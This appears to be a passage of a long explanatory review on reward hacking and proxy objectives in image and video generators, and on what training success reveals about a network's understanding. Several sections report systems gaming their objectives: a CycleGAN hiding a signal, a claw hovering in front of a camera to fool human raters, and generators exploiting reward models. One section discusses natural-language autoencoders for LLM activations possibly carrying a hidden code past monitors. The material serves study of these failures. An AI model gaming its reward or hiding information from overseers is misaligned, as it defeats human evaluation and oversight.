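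$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a set of rooms above one the owner values more, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless.

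This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. By a calculation that is not in the paper, this earns 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the true reward. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 from each, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Limiting the comparison to policies nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't change this. With a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

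Their proof relies on total reward being a weighted sum over how often the agent takes each action in each state. A generator's loss against a fixed discriminator has the same form, because it is an average over outputs. The theorem should therefore apply to generators if the set of possible images is finite, as it is for digital files. A fixed discriminator that doesn't rank all generators exactly by true quality would then rank some pair of them in the wrong order. The proof doesn't cover the Jensen-Shannon divergence, FID or the Inception Score, which are not averages of this kind, although the definition still applies to them.

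Endless imitation fits the definition best, since it involves real policies and the proxy scores the loop higher. The tumours also fit, as does the Inception Score, which was highest for BigGAN-deep's least varied images even though they made the worst training set. Exchanged classes are a borderline case. A tie between a right and a wrong translator is not a reversal, but the loss will be lower for the wrong one if it also draws slightly sharper images. There is no evidence of a reversal for droplets, because the images without them were worse.

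Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict. It treats a proxy as hackable even if training would never find any of the policies it misranks, so a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it doesn't matter that the dishwashing reward undervalues doing so.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative definition that compares the result with a base policy, the starting point for optimisation. Roughly, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under that policy. This definition suits fine-tuned systems. It is little help with an ordinary GAN, which starts with random weights, because a generator that produces false tumours or hidden signals is still better than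 an untrained one.

### When a stronger judge helps

The ideal objective can reward something other than what the designers want, and the discriminator used in training can reward something different from either. A stronger discriminator brings what is rewarded in training closer to the ideal objective, but it can't correct an ideal objective that differs from what the designers want.

| Cause | Effect of a stronger judge | Fixes that address the cause |
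|---|---|---|
| The best solution is wrong | None, or worse results | Comparing tumorous scans only with tumorous scans; giving the end of a run its own value |
| Several solutions are equally good | None | Matched pairs, attribute groups or a smaller generator |
| The judge is too weak | Improvement, sometimes a cure | A larger discriminator, several images at once, unrolling |
| Two learners cooperate | Limited | A filter or noise between them |
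| The score is outside training | Better comparisons until someone optimises the new score | Testing with features nobody used for training or selection |

Strengthening the judge can clearly help even when the judge is a person. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated claw that learned to grasp objects from human feedback. The people saw it from one camera, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The people knew what grasping was but couldn't judge depth well enough to tell whether the claw was doing it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate.

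Strengthening the adversary helped less reliably with concealed attributes, perhaps because an adversary also has to keep up with a changing encoder.

A discriminator that detected the hidden signal's faint pattern would penalize it, but any other trace of the photograph would still help the return translator reconstruct the image. Training would then have to give up some realism or some reconstruction accuracy. A filter instead acts on the channel that carries the signal. This approach fits the diagnosis of Dharna and colleagues, who attribute both the hidden signal and the favoured robot to the range of actions available to the learners.

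### Image generators tuned on learned rewards

The same problems occur in image generators that are not GANs. Developers often fine-tune a text-to-image model with a reward model, a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer or whether a picture matches its prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where the reward model's scores rise while people judge the images to be worse.

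In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, on several rewards. These included HPS, which predicts human preference; GDino, which uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present; and ORM, a vision-language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt. Each version mostly improved on its own kind of reward. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, while training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes centred on objects. All the versions, including one trained on HPS and GDino together, produced structural errors such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets.

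To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, with visible artefacts in only one image of each pair. They counted a reward as correct if it scored the clean image higher, and a tie as half correct.

| Reward | Accuracy | Clean image scored higher | Flawed image scored higher | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
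| GDino | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

The figures suggest different causes. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, two measures of visual quality, scored the flawed image higher more often than not, so optimising them could directly encourage artefacts. GDino and ORM usually gave both images the same score, much as CycleGAN's loss is the same for a correct translation and a swap. When GDino's scores differed, it scored the flawed image lower in 46 of 59 cases (78%), close to the rate for the best reward in the table. GDino therefore rarely favours artefacts, but its frequent ties mean that it seldom penalises them either.

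Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. They ask a general vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as an extra reward. They refined the question's wording automatically with about 200 example images similar to the test images, which may favour ArtifactReward in the comparison. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism score on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

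On that benchmark, even the versions without ArtifactReward scored higher than the original Janus-Pro for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. With HPS alone, realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45. If WISE measures what people want, these models were better than the original despite the duplicated limbs, so they did not hack the reward in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*. But if the limbs matter more than WISE allows, the benchmark penalizes them too little, as the rewards do.

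*GARDO* (2025) reports a simpler failure. When its developers rewarded a generator for text that a recognition program could read, the generator raised this reward at the expense of image quality. A common defence subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum \tilde{R}\Big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty leaves the judge unchanged but limits how far training can exploit it, which is one of the options Skalse and colleagues recommend. It also discourages useful changes.

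*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the reward model harder to exploit instead. It takes the gradient from a version of the reward model that is robust to small changes in its input and weights, so that training can't raise the reward through tiny changes that affect only that network's score. This should help against adversarial patterns, but it is less likely to help with duplicated limbs if the reward model scores a picture with extra arms the same as one with the right number.

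### Round trips with text in the middle

CycleGAN's round trip has also returned, with a written explanation where the map used to be. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a method for describing a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. As *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the objective, the two networks train together to maximise

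$$\cos\big(AR(AV(h)),\, h\big)$$

where $AV$ is the verbaliser, $AR$ the reconstructor, and the cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction. According to the same paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that nothing in this objective forces the explanation to be faithful.

The two networks cooperate, as CycleGAN's translators do, so they could in principle develop a code based on word choice or punctuation. The text can carry much less information than a map. A rough estimate, which comes from none of these papers, is that 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 150,000 carry at most $100 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 1{,}700$ bits, and far fewer if the text has to be fluent, compared with a bound of about 312,000 bits for a small map. But an activation in a medium-sized model consists of thousands of numbers, so the text, like the map, can carry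 less information than its source, and any extra information that reaches the reconstructor lowers the loss.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested what the explanations convey. For 40 conversations, it compared the explanation of an activation with explanations of eight other activations, and a separate scoring model picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead fluent versions of the same explanation with one, two or four false claims, the model picked the original only 56% to 64% of the time, not much better than guessing. An explanation can therefore contain enough to identify an activation, but the test that confirms this barely detects whether its individual claims are true. CycleGAN similarly reconstructed a mislabelled car perfectly.

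A control swapped words mechanically, changing as many words as the false claims had. The original beat these versions no more often than chance. Swapping words should have damaged any code in the exact wording that the scoring model could use, so this result is evidence against such a code. The evidence is weak because a code that only the trained reconstructor could read would not affect a different scoring model. A more direct test is to have another language model reword each explanation, which would disrupt a hidden code roughly as JPEG compression does in a map, and then measure how much the trained reconstructor's accuracy falls.

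Another suspicion is that the verbaliser ignores the activation and merely guesses the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found evidence against this. It used copies of a language model fine-tuned by other researchers to hint at different secret words without ever saying them. Three copies received the same prompt, which contained none of the secret words. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each copy, so the difference had to come from the activations. This rules out guessing from the text as a full explanation, but it doesn't test whether the verbaliser and the reconstructor share a code.

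*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more general objection to using reconstruction as evidence. Researchers have usually checked an explanation of a network by changing an internal state and measuring whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Unlike this kind of intervention, reconstruction depends on the explanation itself, because the reconstructor works only from the text and was trained with the network that wrote it.

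Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used tasks with independent answers to test whether the explanations reveal when a model knows something it hasn't stated, was misled by a hint, or silently made something up. Results on all the evaluations improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing results worse. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern for agents, where the true reward first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps improving. The decline could come from a developing code, or from explanations that become better at identifying activations but less accurate.

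## What training success shows about understanding

People tend to infer that a network understands a task when it does well on its training objective. Adding noise to CycleGAN's maps showed that its reconstructed photographs were weaker evidence of understanding than they would have seemed. Whether the inference holds depends on what "understand" means and on how else the network could have got the same result.

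### Three meanings of "understand"

In one sense, a network understands a task if its behaviour is robust, meaning that its outputs stay correct when the conditions change but the task does not. A translator that understood street maps in this sense would draw correct maps even when the photographs showed an unfamiliar city or were taken in winter.

In another sense, a network understands the task if it has internal variables that match the relevant features, such as a feature map whose values are high wherever there is a road.

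A third meaning also requires those variables to cause the right outputs, so that raising the road variable at a given location makes a road appear there.

A network can satisfy one of these without the others. The encoders that were supposed to hide race still contained information about it, although predicting sentiment did not require it. A huge lookup table could give the right map for every photograph in it without any variable for roads. A generator could use a depth variable in every picture and still draw shadows wrongly because its later layers are inaccurate.

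### How much a result should change your mind

Bayes' rule describes how strongly a result supports one explanation over another. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that CycleGAN really translates photographs into maps, $H$ the hypothesis that it relies on a hidden signal, and $E$ the result of a test. Then

$$\frac{P(U|E)}{P(H|E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(E|U)}{P(E|H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The probabilities in the following examples are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

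If a real translator and one with a hidden signal are equally likely to reach a low cycle-consistency loss, then seeing a low loss should leave someone who started with even odds at even odds. But if, for example, a real translator would pass the noise test 90% of the time and one with a hidden signal 10% of the time, a pass moves even odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the real translator.

For photographs and maps, a very low reconstruction loss may even count against real translation. A map without a hidden signal doesn't show the dots on a roof, so a photograph reconstructed from it should get them wrong. If a network that really translated had a 5% chance of reaching such a low loss, and one that hid a signal had a 50% chance, the odds of real translation would fall from 1:1 to 1:10.

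The ratio also depends on which alternatives are considered. Suppose a translator that consistently exchanges trees and buildings also passes the noise test 90% of the time, since it needs no hidden signal. If half of all wrong translators are of this kind and half hide a signal, a wrong translator passes 50% of the time. The ratio is then only 1.8, and a pass raises the probability that a translator is correct from 50% to about 64%. Comparing a few maps with the correct ones would help more than repeating the noise test on more photographs, because the translator that exchanges labels would pass the noise test again.

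In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named one reason why good scores often distinguish poorly between models. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can behave very differently in use, so telling them apart requires a test under conditions where their behaviour differs. The CycleGAN that drew the same tumour differently after every retraining is an example, since nothing in its objective determined those details.

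### Switching doors on and off

Some of the best evidence that GANs can understand in the causal sense comes from generators of indoor and outdoor scenes. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined whether Progressive GANs have separate internal variables for objects such as doors. They point out that every layer must contain the information needed to locate a door, because the later layers make the picture from it, so finding that information proves little. They asked instead whether a small set of units (individual feature maps) carries it.

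"GAN Dissection" first looks for units that match objects. The method enlarges each unit's feature map to the size of the picture, marks the positions where its value exceeds a threshold, and compares the marked area with a segmentation network's outline of each object. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different viewpoints. The overlap was 0.34, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.

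A unit could match tables without helping to draw them, so Bau and colleagues then intervened. They forced a set of units to zero in one copy of the picture, $x_a$, and to a high value in another, $x_i$. If $s_c(x)$ indicates where object class $c$ appears in picture $x$, the average causal effect of the units is

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

For each class of object, they used gradient descent to find the 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, with the largest effect. Switching off the units for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects from pictures of conference rooms, but switching off the units for tables or chairs only made them smaller and sparser.

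Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs are a defining feature of a conference room for the generator, so it cannot leave them out. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms. A simpler possibility is that information about tables is spread over more than 20 units. In the dining-room generator, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables.

In their most impressive result, Bau and colleagues added doors to churches by setting the same 20 door units to the same high values at one position at a time. On a building, a door appeared with a suitable size, orientation, material and style. In the sky or on a tree, nothing happened, because later layers amplified the change much less there than on buildings. The door units therefore affect the picture in a way that depends on the surroundings, roughly as it should.

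But a causal variable isn't necessarily a sign of competence, since Bau and colleagues also found 20 units that caused visible artefacts. In pictures where these units were strongly active, switching them off lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The door experiment also covers only the kinds of scene the generator trained on. A Progressive GAN trained on churches could place doors sensibly and still be unable to draw the large human figures that appear in front of real churches.

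### Depth maps from StyleGAN

An intrinsic image shows one property of a scene at every pixel, such as depth, the direction each surface faces (its normal), the surface's own colour without lighting (albedo) or shading. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) found in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* that StyleGAN can produce such images although its training data contained none.

They left the generator unchanged and added an offset $d$ to the latent code $w$ that controls its layers. For each property, they used an existing predictor $P$ to estimate the property in generated bedrooms, then searched for the single offset that made the generator draw the same thing:

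$$d^* = \arg\min_d\; \mathbb{E}_w\,\|G(w+d) - P(G(w))\|_1$$

The search typically used about 2,000 scenes, though 200 were often enough, and took less than two minutes. The resulting offset also worked for other generated scenes. With the depth offset, for example, StyleGAN produced a depth map of any bedroom it could generate.

StyleGAN's depth estimates differed from the reference predictor's by an average of 0.102, compared with 0.124 to 0.139 for four networks built to estimate depth. Its surface normals differed by 0.083, worse than the roughly 0.050 for three specialised networks. The researchers had no true depths or normals, so these figures measure agreement with a predictor. The depth comparison also favours StyleGAN because its offset was fitted to the reference predictor's estimates.

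StyleGAN's normals were also more consistent under different lighting. Changing the lighting in a scene doesn't move its surfaces, but it shifted the specialised networks' estimates by 8 degrees on average, while StyleGAN's hardly changed.

To test whether a suitable offset can make StyleGAN produce any transformation of its pictures, Bhattad and colleagues searched for one that would swap the left and right halves. They found none that worked. This suggests that depth and normals are easier to obtain from StyleGAN than an arbitrary rearrangement of pixels, though one failed transformation can't show how unusual they are.

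### Why reading a feature is not enough

StyleGAN's depth maps are good evidence of understanding in the second sense, having matching internal variables, but weaker evidence that StyleGAN uses depth to generate ordinary pictures.

Suppose a layer contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the later layers set the size of a lamp to $3a$. If $b$ equals the lamp's distance, anyone can read the distance exactly from the layer, but changing $b$ has no effect on the picture. If $a$ and $b$ always rise and fall together in the data, the only way to tell which of them determines the size is to change one and hold the other constant.

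A probe, meaning a classifier or predictor trained on a network's internal values, can also do some of the computation itself. A large enough probe could learn to estimate depth from the finished pixels, so its success would not be evidence about the generator. Bhattad and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they use a single offset, which leaves the computation to the generator's own layers.

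But their offset replaces the picture with a depth map instead of changing the depth of one object and leaving the rest of the scene alone. A stricter test would be to find the internal values that encode a lamp's distance, increase them, and check whether the lamp shrinks, moves behind nearer objects and casts a different shadow. The door experiment is closer to this test than the depth maps are.

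One result hints that StyleGAN does use the properties. A picture should equal its albedo multiplied by its shading, and the albedo and shading images that StyleGAN produced came close to this even though the researchers had searched for the two offsets separately. This could be because the generator combines albedo and shading to make the picture, or because both images were accurate.

### Shadows and vanishing points

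If generators represent depth and surfaces, their pictures should follow the rules of perspective. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues tested this in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) by training three classifiers to tell real photographs from generated ones without access to pixels. One received outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the picture, and the third a perspective field, which describes each pixel's orientation relative to the horizon and vanishing points.

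Generated pictures also have telltale textures. To rule these out as the explanation for the results, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on pixels and collected the pictures on which it did no better than guessing. On these, the best geometric classifier reached an AUROC of 0.82 for indoor scenes and 0.84 for outdoor ones, where 0.5 is chance. Across all the tests, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97. The classifiers had trained on pictures from Kandinsky-v3, a text-to-image model, but they also worked on pictures from four of the five other generators tested, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

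The classifiers detect differences in geometry, which aren't always errors. Generated images of rooms might contain fewer straight lines than real photographs, or use more conventional angles, and still obey every rule of perspective. The researchers reduced this risk by using captions of the real photographs as prompts. They also mapped the areas that influenced each decision, which in their examples contained shadows pointing in different directions and walls with inconsistent vanishing points. The programs that extract lines and shadows may also pass on some effects of texture.

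These results don't contradict the depth maps, because Sarkar and colleagues didn't test StyleGAN, and a generator can have a rough depth map without drawing accurate perspective. They argue that perspective and shadows require precise coordination between distant parts of a picture, which is also why generated faces often have mismatched earlobes. They doubted that more data alone would fix this. But their evidence comes from the generators of 2023 and early 2024, and their paper's title ends with "for now".

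### The same skull from two networks

A network could pass every possible test of its outputs and still be poorly organised inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, so the researchers could examine the network's complete behaviour. They could also display each internal unit as a picture.

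One network that draws a nearly symmetric skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce that skull. The two pictures looked the same.

The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the layers before the output contained an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the finished picture.

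The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and the result usually still looked like a skull. In the trained network, every change they tried distorted the picture in a way that had no recognisable meaning. They call the trained network's internal organisation fractured, because it handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones.

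A network with an orderly structure could look disorganised when its units are examined one at a time, if its features correspond to combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues tested whether this explained the trained network's appearance by displaying the main directions of variation in each layer and by changing all the weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

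*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) discusses these results and describes the general case, in which representations are equivalent under observation but disagree under intervention. No test of the skull's pixels could have told the two networks apart. Even a perfect score on every possible input would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Kumar and colleagues argue that even if every pixel is right, the difference matters when someone wants to adapt the network, for example to draw a different face, because a network with one mechanism for both sides can change both at once. The weight changes support this for the skull. Extending the argument to large models is more speculative, because the experiments concern a few tiny networks, and visitors had selected the evolved ones from a vast number of less interesting pictures, perhaps favouring networks that were easy to vary.

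### Realistic videos with wrong physics

Video models are a larger test of robust behaviour, because a real recording shows what should happen next. Most aren't GANs, but the inference is the same: a model that can continue a video convincingly must have learned some physics.

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles, for a total of 396 videos. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a description, and generates the next five seconds. The score is based on how closely the generated video matches the recording in where, when and how much movement occurs, and in its pixels. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the recording as closely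 as a second recording of the same experiment would.

To measure realism separately, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can process video, a real and a generated continuation and asked which was generated. Accuracy near 50% means the generated videos are hard to tell from real ones.

| Video model | Physics-IQ score | Generated video recognised |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
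| Lumiere, several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos of the eight models but had the lowest physics score. In one of Runway's videos, a burning match was lowered towards water, and a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire. The sequence was impossible, although each frame looked realistic.

Some of Sora's low score has little to do with physics. Sora often cut to another shot or moved the camera despite instructions, and the score penalises both. The researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across the eight models, but with so few models a correlation needs to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. Their data therefore show that a realistic video can be physically wrong, but not that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated.

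Scores have since risen. In *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues still considered the models' physical understanding severely limited, but improved it by about 6% with a reward from V-JEPA 2, a separate network trained on natural videos. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a score of 62.0 for continuing a video, about seven points above the previous best and more than twice the best score of early 2025. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes newer models, such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, as markedly more capable than those in the original test.

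A combination of networks achieved the score of 62.0, though. The method generates several videos, uses a second network to steer them towards plausible physics, and keeps the best. The video model can evidently produce better continuations than it usually does, but the second network provides part of the information about which ones are better.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test prompts were unclear or wrong. One described a paintbrush rotating on a rotating platform, but the platform stood still. In 59 of the 198 recordings, the score also counted movement that wasn't part of the physical effect, such as the motion of the apparatus.

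Rädsch and colleagues corrected both problems and tested six newer models. Better prompts raised the scores of all but one, so the original benchmark had underestimated how well those models handle physics. Removing the irrelevant movement lowered every score, so the original scores had also partly rewarded that movement. With these corrections and a new way of averaging, the leading model, Wan 2.2, fell to third place, and the Kendall correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings. The improvement since 2025 is probably real, given its size, but small differences between models on the original benchmark are weak evidence that one handles physics better than another.

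### When understanding is the cheapest solution

A good reply to this scepticism is that each shortcut works only under some conditions, so a network trained on many conditions needs many shortcuts. At some point, learning what they have in common takes fewer weights than learning each one separately. If each special rule took 10 weights and a general mechanism took 1,000 (again, only illustrative numbers), the general mechanism would take fewer weights once there were more than 100 kinds of scene. On this view, if the objective is demanding enough, understanding is the solution that needs the fewest weights.

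In the version of this argument that Motamed and colleagues describe for video, a model can't predict the next frame without knowing how objects fall or liquids mix. They note that language models learned grammar just by predicting text. Bhattad and colleagues speculate that StyleGAN represents depth and albedo because these are an efficient way to store what it needs to draw a room. The door units also fit the argument, since the model used the same 20 for buildings of many styles.

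In the skull experiment, gradient descent found a patchwork even though an orderly solution fitted into the same architecture, so gradient descent doesn't automatically find an orderly solution when one exists. Although this seems to be a counterexample, drawing a single picture is not a demanding objective, and training didn't reward the network for being able to open the mouth or draw another face. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the same network had to draw thousands of faces.

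The argument also holds only if the intended solution is the best one under the objective. Of the causes of failure compared earlier, it can therefore apply to a discriminator that is too weak, but not to an objective that itself rewards false tumours or scores a digit and its substitute equally.

Closing a shortcut has sometimes improved a network's results, as expected when the intended solution is the best one. CycleGAN's translations between digital actors improved after noise weakened the hidden signal, and hair began to move with the head after Nvidia's researchers removed StyleGAN2's position cues.
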